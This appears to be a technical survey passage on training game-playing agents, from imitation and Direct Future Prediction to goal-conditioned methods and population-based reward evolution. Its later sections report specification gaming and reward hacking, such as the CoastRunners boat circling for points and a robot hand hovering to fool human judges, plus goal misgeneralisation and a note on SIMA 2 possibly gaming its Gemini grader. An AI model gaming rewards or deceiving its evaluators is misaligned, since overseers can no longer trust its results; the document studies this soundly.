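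More play also helps little if an agent hardly ever reaches the reward. Tao and Konidaris (2026) built *JAXenstein*, a set of first-person mazes, and trained agents with memory on a scalar reward, alone and with two kinds of curiosity bonus. None did well in the easiest of the mazes taken from DeepMind Lab. Even in a small test maze, agents learned the task only with a curiosity bonus. In Battle, by contrast, an untrained agent constantly meets monsters and supplies.

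General-purpose agents now come close to human players on many first-person tasks. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that follows written instructions in a range of three-dimensional games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as experienced players under the same time limits. Combat remained one of its weaker skills. For example, hunting a deer in *Valheim* requires a careful approach and split-second decisions if the animal runs.

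*Cortex* (2026), a study of agents for *Quake*, explains why success in Doom experiments does not carry over to complete levels. Most ViZDoom tasks are short fights, while the first level of *Quake* has a winding route over several floors, with doors, lifts and a wall button, and requires the player to aim up and down.

### What trains current game agents

Two of the bots in the 2017 Doom competition, Marvin and Axon, learned to copy recorded human games before they trained on rewards. This method, called imitation or behaviour cloning, is now common. The agent learns to predict which buttons a person pressed in each situation, so it gets a target for every action without needing a reward.

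*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a game agent by imitation alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) combined imitation with predictions of the future and a reward. Its agent, Dreamer 4, is a successor to the Dreamer agent that learned from its own play to collect diamonds in *Minecraft*.

| Agent | Imitation | Future prediction | Reward |
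|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of play in over 1,000 games | none | none |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of *Minecraft* | video, actions and rewards | the model's own estimate of task completion |
| SIMA 2 | human play in ten environments, with added reasoning text | none beyond its language-model training | verified task completion, later a score from Gemini |

NitroGen's recordings come from videos in which players show their controller in a corner of the screen. A separate network reads the button presses from this picture with 96% accuracy. Magne and colleagues discarded stretches with little activity because an agent trained on all the footage did nothing too often. The finished agent generates the next 16 actions from a single frame.

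To test how much this experience helped in an unfamiliar game, the researchers left one game out of the training and then trained the agent on 30 hours of recordings from it. On some tasks, the agent's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of an identical network trained only on those 30 hours. The average gain across tests with different amounts of data was 10%.

*Cortex* also uses imitation, with image features that stay fixed during training. Imitation avoids the choice between measurements and rewards, but it does not directly train the agent to play better than the people in the recordings.

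Dreamer 4 goes further by training in three phases, all from recordings, without playing the real game. It first learns to predict video. It then learns to predict the human player's actions and the rewards, for the current step and the next eight:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p(a_{t+n}\mid h_t)-\sum_{n=0}^{8}\ln p(r_{t+n}\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's summary of the situation at step *t*, $a_{t+n}$ is the action *n* steps later and $r_{t+n}$ is the reward at that step. Like DFP, Dreamer 4 makes predictions for several future moments at once, but the reward is a single number that marks the completion of a task. In the last training phase, the agent practises inside its own video model and learns to maximise the predicted reward. Its estimates of later rewards come from TD targets.

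Hafner and colleagues found that imitation worked better when it started from the features learned by video prediction than from an untrained network or from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text. Part of the advantage over the untrained network may come from extra data, since video prediction used all the recordings and imitation used only the relevant parts. Training on reward then improved the results further, most for the hardest items. The full agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its one-hour episodes, compared with 11% for the agent based on Gemma 3, and found diamonds in 0.7%.

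In Dreamer 4, future prediction and reward both improved how well the agent played after learning from a fixed set of recordings, but in different ways. The reward phase changed only the small networks that choose actions and estimate values, while the large network that interprets the video stayed frozen.

SIMA 2 gets its knowledge of images and language from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, but that knowledge was not enough to play. Without training on game actions, the version of Gemini used in the agent completed 3.2% of the tasks, and a larger version completed 7.0%. The SIMA Team first trained the agent by imitation, then rewarded it for completing tasks that a program could verify.

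In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that its earlier training had not included. Gemini watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. Over several rounds, the agent's scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, on every task in a fixed set, and on some tasks they exceeded those of human players. Because Gemini's scores both trained the agent and measured its progress, some of the improvement could come from the agent learning to match Gemini's scoring rather than to play better.

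These methods ease the problem DFP was meant to solve, because an agent that already has good image features needs much less information from its reward.

None of the three agents has separate targets for quantities such as health or ammunition. *Minecraft* shows health and items on the screen, so Dreamer 4 must predict them as part of the picture, but they occupy few pixels. Its video model predicts these details less reliably than the scene as a whole, and inventory items in its predictions are sometimes unclear or change over time. A separate target for the number of each item would penalise those errors directly.

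## Changing an agent's goal after training

An agent that predicts each measurement separately and one that predicts only their weighted sum should make the same choices as long as the weights stay fixed. If someone changes the weights, only the first agent can recombine its predictions using the new ones. Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested whether this works in practice.

### Five goals in the Battle maze

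"Learning to Act by Predicting the Future" compares three versions of Direct Future Prediction (DFP), each trained with different goals. The first always had the standard Battle goal. The second received new random weights between 0 and 1 for the measurements in every episode, so the importance of each measurement varied, but a higher value was never bad. The third received weights between −1 and 1, so even health could be desirable in one episode and undesirable in the next.

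The researchers then tested each agent on five goals without further training. Each cell shows the average frags, health and ammunition at the end of an episode, and the goal weights are listed in the same order.

| Test goal (frags, health, ammunition) | Trained on the standard goal | Trained on weights from 0 to 1 | Trained on weights from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 33.6 / 97.0 / 83.4 | 31.5 / 96.9 / 92.3 | 28.9 / 94.3 / 49.3 |
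| Frags only (1, 0, 0) | 11.5 / −3.7 / 0.3 | 20.6 / 30.0 / 4.3 | 24.6 / 70.9 / 21.8 |
| Pacifist (−1, 1, 1) | 0.0 / −2.0 / 28.6 | 0.2 / 4.4 / 22.1 | 0.0 / 83.6 / 89.4 |
| Waste ammunition (0, 0, −1) | 1.7 / −8.3 / 1.0 | 1.2 / −7.5 / 1.9 | 1.7 / −8.6 / 0.9 |
| Health only (0, 1, 0) | 2.6 / 2.7 / 0.7 | 6.6 / 77.8 / 9.0 | 7.9 / 69.6 / 3.0 |

Agents trained without knowing the final goal did only a little worse on the standard task. The two agents trained with random goals averaged 31.5 and 28.9 frags, 6% and 14% below the specialist's 33.6.

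When its goal changed to health alone, the specialist finished with 2.7 points of health on average, while the other two agents finished with 77.8 and 69.6. The specialist had finished with 97 points under the standard goal, so it would have kept far more health by continuing to pursue that goal.

The pacifist goal rewards health and ammunition and penalises kills. The agent trained only on weights from 0 to 1 stopped killing almost completely, but it ended with 4.4 points of health, compared with 83.6 for the agent trained with negative weights. All three agents managed to waste their ammunition, but that is a weak test because it only requires shooting.

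### What a prediction assumes about later actions

DFP's predictions depend on how the agent plays after the action it is considering. If an agent trained to fight is given the goal of staying healthy instead, its predictions still describe what would happen if it went on fighting.

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a traveller in a new city. The best café scores 1 for coffee and 0 for food, and the best restaurant scores 0 for coffee and 1 for food. The traveller can also explore, which subtracts 0.05 from each score, and find a place that scores about 0.71 on both. If the traveller gives coffee and food a weight of 1 each, the café and the restaurant are each worth 1, while exploring and then choosing the place that serves both is worth 1.41 − 0.10 = 1.31.

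Now suppose the traveller learned to predict results while caring only about coffee. Exploring always ended at the café during that time, so the predicted value of exploring under the new weights is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The traveller goes straight to the café and never finds the better place. Learning to predict while caring only about food would lead to the same mistake.

An agent using old predictions can therefore miss a better plan, but it should not normally do worse than before. A classic result in dynamic programming is that an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under its old policy does at least as well as that policy. With accurate predictions, the specialist in Doom should have kept about 97 points of health. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover DFP, which predicts only 32 steps ahead, but such a large fall suggests that the predictions were wrong.

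The unfamiliar goal input is a likely cause, and it may also have hurt this agent when it pursued only frags. Dosovitskiy and Koltun changed both the goal given to the network and the weights used to rank the actions. One way to check would be to keep giving the network the standard goal and use the new weights only for the ranking.

### Universal value functions and successor features

In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value functions, which take a description of the goal as an extra input. For a goal with weights **w**, such a function gives $Q^*(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then plays optimally for that goal. After training on some goals, a network can estimate the values for others. Dosovitskiy and Koltun name this framework as the closest to their own.

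This works if similar goals have similar values, and if the network has trained on enough goals to learn the pattern. Borsa and colleagues give an example where it can go wrong. An agent can wait and receive nothing, or end the episode and receive a reward of *w*, which may be negative. The best possible value is *w* when *w* is positive and 0 otherwise. A network that has trained on only a few values of *w* may fit a smooth curve through the sharp bend at zero and choose the wrong action near it.

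Successor features instead use the structure of the reward. André Barreto and colleagues introduced them in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), building on an earlier idea of Peter Dayan's. Let **φ** be a list of what happens in one step, such as a kill or a change in health, and let the reward be the weighted sum $\boldsymbol{\phi}^{\top}\mathbf{w}$. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of these events that the agent can expect:

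$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\boldsymbol{\phi}_{i+1}\,\Big|\,S_t=s,\ A_t=a\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a)=\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

The second equation gives the value of the policy for any new weights, with no further learning. DFP's predictions are similar to successor features in that both total the changes in each measurement, but DFP uses fixed horizons and no discounting. Its predictions are also trained on real outcomes, whereas successor features are usually learned by TD.

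Because successor features describe a single policy, an agent can store them for several policies and compare them all under the new weights **w**′:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf{w}'$$

In generalised policy improvement, an agent uses stored predictions about its old policies to choose each action for a new goal. If the predictions are accurate, the agent does at least as well on the new goal as any of those policies would. In Doom, an agent that had learned one policy for fighting and another for gathering supplies could switch between them from moment to moment. It still might not find a plan that neither policy includes.

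Borsa and colleagues combine the two ideas in a network that computes $\boldsymbol{\psi}(s,a,\mathbf{z})^{\top}\mathbf{w}$. The vector **z** selects the policy that the predictions are based on, and **w** is the goal used to score them. DFP uses one vector for both purposes. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes that setting **z** equal to **w** turns the combined method back into a universal value function.

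### Giving a scalar agent the weights as input

A designer can also make a scalar-reward agent adjustable by giving it the reward weights as an input. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a particle that had to reach a target while balancing speed against fuel use. After each step, they stored the experience several times, each with different random weights and the reward the agent would have received under them, so the agent could learn about several goals from one step of play.

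The finished agent adjusted its speed to the weights and came close to the best possible result for most of them. It failed when only fuel mattered, because it kept accelerating slightly when the best plan was to stay still. The task was far simpler than Doom, with no images to interpret.

This approach needs the separate measurements during training, because the reward cannot be recalculated without them, but the network does not have to predict them separately. Two studies tested whether it should predict them separately or not.

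Borsa and colleagues compared the alternatives in a first-person room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. They trained the agents on four goals, each of which rewarded collecting one kind of object, then tested them on new weights, including negative ones for objects to avoid. All the agents did well, but those with successor features collected considerably more reward than those that took the weights as input and predicted a single value.

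However, the successor-feature agents also trained on 30 random variations of the current goal at a time, while the scalar agents trained only on the original four goals. This wider training may explain some of the difference, and Friedman and Fontaine's method would also allow it for a scalar agent.

The results also depended on which policy the predictions assumed. The agents did well when they used the new weights to score their four familiar policies. Adding the network's predictions for a policy suited to the new goal sometimes made the results worse, especially when the goal had negative weights. Borsa and colleagues think errors in the predictions for this less familiar policy are a likely reason. DFP always relies on predictions for the new goal, so similar errors could explain its failure on the pacifist goal.

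Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) made a closer comparison in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their game Minecart, the agent sees a map from above, mines two kinds of ore and sells them at a base. The weights are the prices of the ores and of fuel, which change while the agent is learning. Two of the agents had nearly the same network, took the prices as input and trained on randomly chosen past prices. For each action, one predicted a single value and the other predicted a separate value for each ore and for fuel.

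The table shows their average regret over the last 250,000 steps. Regret is the gap between the best possible result and the agent's, so lower is better. The last column shows an improved version that also trained on the current prices at every update. The diverse memory keeps past episodes with a wide range of results, so useful examples are available when prices change.

| Price changes and memory | One value | Separate values | Separate values, improved training |
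|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and large, ordinary memory | 0.302 | 0.218 | 0.184 |
| Rare and large, diverse memory | 0.253 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Frequent and gradual, ordinary memory | 0.273 | 0.149 | 0.069 |
| Frequent and gradual, diverse memory | 0.267 | 0.149 | 0.064 |

Separate values reduced regret by 28–60% in Minecart, which is good evidence that they help when goals change, even if the scalar agent receives the same weights. A network with separate outputs has the multiplication by these weights built in, while the scalar network has to learn it from examples. Minecart is a small game, so the size of the benefit could be quite different in Doom.

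Abels and colleagues also tried learning the best possible value for each objective separately and then applying the weights. This did poorly unless one objective far outweighed the others. As in van Seijen and colleagues' hybrid method, each value was based on a different plan, and the cart could not carry out all of them.

An agent that predicts objectives separately can also use what it learns for one goal to pursue another. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) trained one network for all possible weightings of the objectives. To calculate a training target for one weighting, the method searches the solutions for other weightings and uses the one that scores best. With random goals in *Super Mario Bros.*, this roughly doubled the average result compared with a method that did not share solutions. Both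 methods predicted the objectives separately, so the gain came from the training rule. The agent could also estimate a user's unknown weighting after a few trial episodes in which it received only a scalar reward.

### A second network that chooses the goal

Someone still has to choose the weights, and the best choice may change during a game. In *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks*, Kai Olav Ellefsen and Jim Torresen used a small second network to choose them. It receives the character's current ammunition, health and frags, and outputs the three goal weights for DFP. The researchers used a DFP agent already trained on weights from −1 to 1 and left its predictions unchanged.

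The researchers trained the second network with an evolutionary algorithm because no one knew the correct weights to give it as examples. The algorithm tested 50 networks in the game, kept the best, changed them at random and repeated the process for 100 generations. The researchers compared the result with DFP's standard goal and with a simple rule that switched to gathering health and avoiding kills whenever health fell below 50%.

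In the original Battle task, the evolved network did no better than the standard goal. The agent already killed monsters quickly without taking much damage, so its objectives rarely conflicted. A harder version doubled the monsters' health, started the character with 10% health and no ammunition, and subtracted 100 from the score for dying. In this version, the evolved network did significantly better than both alternatives. It put more weight on ammunition when the character had little, and more on attacking once it had some.

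In another version, which had no ammunition, the evolved network again did best, even against a fixed pacifist goal. It often gave ammunition a positive weight anyway. Ellefsen and Torresen suggest that this kept the character moving towards objects that looked a little like ammunition, and so away from danger.

They say that adapting the goal was about ten times faster than training a new agent, based on 5,000 one-minute episodes compared with about 95,000 for DFP. But they also say that each test averaged eight games, which would mean the search took about 40,000 games, still less than half of DFP's training. They didn't compare it with a scalar-reward agent that takes weights as input, though a second network could adjust those weights in the same way.

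### Asking for a particular result

Goal weights control how much the agent values each outcome, but they don't specify how much of it to produce. Another family of agents takes the desired result as an input. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow commands such as "obtain this much total reward within this much time". The network uses the desired return to predict the action, rather than predicting the return from an action.

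*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) describes the procedure. For training, the program picks a random moment in a past episode and calculates how much reward followed and how many steps remained. The network learns to output the action the agent took, given the situation and those two numbers. During play, the program updates the command after every step. If the command is five kills in 200 steps and the agent makes two in the first 50, the command becomes three kills in 150 steps.

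*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to recorded games, using a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network receives the sequence of past situations and actions, along with the return still wanted at each step, and outputs the next action. It matched or beat the leading methods of its kind on Atari and several other benchmarks. However, a single return specifies only the total reward, not how the agent should earn it. *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to robot-arm tasks with several possible goals.

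Agents trained to achieve a requested return can choose badly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action always earns 5, while another earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In past experience, only the gamble earned 10, so an agent asked for 10 will choose it, although it earns only 1 on average. DFP predicts average results and would choose the safe action. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) shows that chance events can also stop training from settling on a solution.

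*Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (Schmid and Frosio, 2026) uses separate desired returns for three aspects of driving in the racing game *Trackmania*. The training data was about 21 minutes of recorded human play, with no rewards from the game. A vision-language model estimated whether the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier. The agent learned to choose key presses that matched the desired amount of each over the next 1.5 seconds. A designer can use this method to create measurements that a game does not provide.

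The instructions had only a small effect. The car spent 43% of the time in the middle of the road when told to maximise its time there, and 37% when told to minimise it. An agent that copied the same recordings without any instructions spent 45% of its time there and hit the barriers less often than the car did under either instruction. The effect was clear in the first bend but faded later in the lap, probably because small errors had taken the car into situations missing from the recordings.

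### Aiming for a balance between objectives

Cilan and Özgövde (2026), in *UBCL*, trained an agent to match a particular style of play. In their two-against-two game, players score by collecting coins, collecting diamonds or killing opponents. Six numbers describe a player's style, including the share of points from each source, how much of the map the player visits and the distance to their teammate. Each agent receives its current style **b** and a random target style **b**\*, and its reward is

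$$r_t=\lambda\,\frac{\|\mathbf{b}_{t-1}-\mathbf{b}^{*}\|-\|\mathbf{b}_t-\mathbf{b}^{*}\|}{\|\mathbf{b}^{*}\|}$$

The agent gains reward when it moves closer to the target and loses reward when it moves away. Since **b** starts at zero, the rewards over an episode add up to λ times $1-\|\mathbf{b}_T-\mathbf{b}^{*}\|/\|\mathbf{b}^{*}\|$. The agent earns the maximum total, λ, if it matches the target exactly.

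This is a scalar reward, but it can express a goal that fixed weights on DFP's measurements cannot. A weight on kills always favours either more kills or fewer, depending on its sign, so it cannot make a moderate number a goal for its own sake. Cilan and Özgövde compared their agent with one that took reward weights as input, using the same network and amount of training. Over 1,000 games, the agent with weights mostly played in extreme styles, while theirs also played in the styles in between.

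The agent was less accurate when a target depended on another player. The largest errors were in the distance to the teammate, who was pursuing a different random target. The agent also moved more than requested, possibly because it could not score points while meeting the lowest movement targets.

### Time horizons and missing measurements

New weights also cannot make an agent predict further ahead. DFP's goal vector could give different weights to its six time offsets, but the longest is 32 steps. A player who wanted to save ammunition for a fight a minute later would have to retrain the network with longer offsets. Successor features are similarly restricted because their discount factor is fixed during training. Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning is more flexible because the time limit is part of the command, though the agent still needs experience with similar limits.

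The new goal may also involve something the agent never learned to predict, such as exploration. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees still hold when the features cannot express the new reward exactly. But if the goal has little to do with the existing measurements, the designer has to add a new measurement and train the agent to predict it.

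## How the chosen reward or measurements shape behaviour

Whether an agent trains on a scalar reward or a vector of measurements, its designer decides which events count, how much each is worth and how far ahead the agent looks. Those decisions can fail to reflect what the designer wants. In a shooter, the aim is usually easy to state, but an agent rewarded only for achieving it may receive rewards too rarely to learn.

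### Evolving the weights in Capture the Flag

One response is to set only the final aim by hand and let a search find the reward weights. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Capture the Flag, a team game in *Quake III Arena*. A player scores by touching the flag at the other team's base and carrying it home while their own flag is safe at their base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

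A reward for winning comes once per match, after 4,500 actions. Quake also keeps a running score, and the researchers built the agents' reward from 13 kinds of event that can affect it. The table shows some of these events.

| Event | Quake's default points | Sign of the evolved weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags the opponent carrying the flag | 2 | + |
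| The agent tags another opponent | 1 | + |
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent | 0 | − |
| The opponents capture the flag | 0 | − |

Each agent had its own weight for every event, and its reward at each step was the weight of whatever had just happened. The method therefore has two objectives:

$$J_{\text{inner}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}}=P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

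Here $\rho_t$ is the event at step *t* and *w* gives its weight. Reinforcement learning changed the network to raise the inner objective, and an evolutionary search changed the event weights to raise the outer one. Thirty agents trained at once, playing with and against one another. From time to time the program compared two of them, and if one seemed clearly weaker, that agent copied the other's network, event weights and training settings. Each copied event weight or setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent played 1,000 games before the next change.

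Early in training, the agents' reward gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. The agents defended their home base more often as the penalty grew. Quake's default points include no such penalty, although a team loses if it concedes more captures than it makes.

The researchers also trained agents without some of these parts and tested them on "fetch", a version of the game with no opponents. None of the agents in the table had trained on fetch.

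| Training | Reward | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing copies of itself | default points | 9 |
| Population of 30 | default points | 14 |
| Population of 30 | evolved weights | 23 |
| Population of 30, network with fast and slow memory | evolved weights | 37 |

The middle two rows differ only in the reward, so evolving the reward's weights added nine flags, an increase of 64%. The new network added another 14 flags. Fetch tests how well two agents find and carry flags, not how well they fight, so the benefit in the full game may be larger or smaller.

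An agent whose reward depended only on whether it won, drew or lost learned nothing. Like every agent in the study, it also trained on UNREAL's auxiliary tasks of pixel control and reward prediction, but these didn't make up for such a sparse reward.

In the full game, Synced (2019) reports that the finished agents had a rating of 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones, on the Elo scale of playing strength. The study adds teammates' ratings together, so two of these agents would beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) show that the best agent trained on Quake's default points peaked below the strong humans. Fast reactions helped the finished agents, but strong players still won only 21% of games against them when the agents' reactions were delayed by about a quarter of a second.

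The designers still chose the 13 events and whether each weight started out positive or negative. The search could not add events to the list or reverse a weight's sign, since changing a weight by 20% never does so. The method also needs an outer objective that a computer can check and that matches the real aim. Winning meets both conditions in Capture the Flag, and *Sample Factory* used it in the same way for its self-play duels in *Doom*.

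### Points without the race

Players of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

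In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended result. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, a simulated robot was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The robot turned the brick upside down instead of stacking it. A better reward would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the two bricks to line up, but designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

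The learning algorithm worked well in *CoastRunners*, since the boat found a way to score more than people do. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame the specification. They expect correct specifications to matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one misses. They treat the game's targets as badly designed reward shaping. A potential-based bonus for progress around the course would have cancelled out each time the boat circled the lagoon.

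An agent can still earn reward without doing the intended task when the reward is learned from human judgements. One simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human judge as if it were grasping it.

### Nine wrong rewards, tested on purpose

Examples like these show that specification gaming happens, but not how often or when. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied it in controlled experiments on four simulated tasks: directing self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each task, they defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies for it, nine in total. They trained agents on the proxies and measured how much true reward the agents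 earned.

In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars drive on the highway at 20 metres a second while one waits. The average speed is 19 metres a second. If the car merges and all 20 slow to 18, the average falls to 18. The proxy is therefore higher when the car stays on the slip road, even though that car never finishes its commute.

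The researchers varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of these drops.

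Sorting the nine cases by the researchers' own categories shows a pattern that matters for measurement vectors.

| What was wrong with the proxy | Cases | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities, or one missing | 4 | 3 |
| Right kind of quantity, measured in only part of the road network | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the wrong quantities did more damage than weighting the right ones badly. Nine hand-made cases are too few to make this a rule, and the categories aren't sharply separated. Three misweightings did no harm when the researchers enlarged the agent's network, but one of them, in *Riverraid*, lowered the true reward when they trained the agent for longer instead.

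The epidemic task most clearly shows the effect of leaving a quantity out of the reward. The proxy covered public health and the economy but not the political cost of restrictions. The larger network incurred that cost by imposing strict rules before there were visible signs of infection. It still did well on everything the proxy measured, because it kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low.

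Some wrong rewards are harmless. In another *Riverraid* task, the true reward was the game's score, but the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

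### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two possible policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

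The agent could switch to a policy that improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. If no such switch is possible, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is safe if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another. A proxy that rewards only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

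Even the safe proxy can give a worse policy a higher score once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards, while one that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation and takes each action:

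$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of visits. If an agent can adjust these frequencies freely, and the two rewards rank policies differently, some small adjustment will raise one sum and lower the other. The only exceptions are a reward that is the same for every policy and a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. A useful simplification of the true reward is therefore never completely safe for an agent that can follow any policy.

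Safe simplifications can exist if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem on this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

The definition is strict, because it asks whether any harmful improvement exists and not whether training is likely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test that compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising it produces a policy π that does worse than the base:

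$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

An agent doesn't have to be perfect to pass this test, but a traffic controller that does worse than ordinary drivers fails it. A strong correlation between the true and proxy rewards offers little protection on its own. Most of Pan and colleagues' tasks had one, and some of the agents still hacked the proxy.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. The best-known demonstration uses *CoinRun*, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent is rewarded for collecting the coin, which is what the designers want, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

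In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour collecting the coin over going right. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often.

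This failure, goal misgeneralisation, is different from specification gaming, and a designer can tell them apart by looking at the reward. The boat in *CoastRunners* scored higher than people, so a designer could not see the problem in its score, and fixing it takes a better reward. The *CoinRun* agent lost reward as soon as the coin moved, and the fix is more varied training.

Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of skill. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's agent performed worse in mazes with unfamiliar wall textures, whereas the *CoinRun* agent still played well but used its skill to go to the wrong place.

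Direct Future Prediction (DFP) could have the same problem. Suppose its measurements were coins collected and distance travelled. In training, reaching the end of the level would always bring a coin, so the network could learn to predict one whenever the end was near. Even with all the weight on coins, the character would still go right, towards the end of the level.

### What a measurement vector can and can't fix

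With a fixed goal vector, DFP's objective is equivalent to a scalar reward, so Skalse and colleagues' result applies to it too. Suppose a designer values a kill at 1 and a point of health at 1/60, but sets the agent's weights to 1 for kills and 0 for health. An action that adds 0.1 expected kills and loses 12 points of health raises the agent's objective by 0.1, but the designer would value it at 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Predicting health separately does not change this choice, because health has no weight in the objective.

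The damage from giving a measurement zero weight can vary. In Dosovitskiy and Koltun's tests with a goal of kills alone, their standard agent usually finished dead, while the one trained on both positive and negative weights kept most of its health. A zero weight gives an agent no direct reason to protect something, but its behaviour also depends on how it was trained and whether that thing is useful for the rest of the goal.

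The choice of horizon can also leave out outcomes that matter. If a DFP agent with its usual 32-step limit raced the boat in *CoastRunners* and measured only whether it had finished, it would predict the same result for every action until the last four seconds of the race. The designer would need to add a measurement of progress along the course, which the game's score also lacked.

A measurement vector is easier to repair than a scalar reward only if the network already predicts the neglected quantity.

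Separate predictions have a clearer advantage when someone wants to know why an agent acted as it did. In the invented fight used earlier to explain DFP, the agent preferred attacking to running for a health kit by a margin of 0.175, which breaks down like this:

| Measurement | Attack | Run to the health kit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frags | +1.40 | +0.10 | +1.30 |
| Health | −0.40 | +0.375 | −0.775 |
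| Ammunition | −0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.475 | +0.175 |

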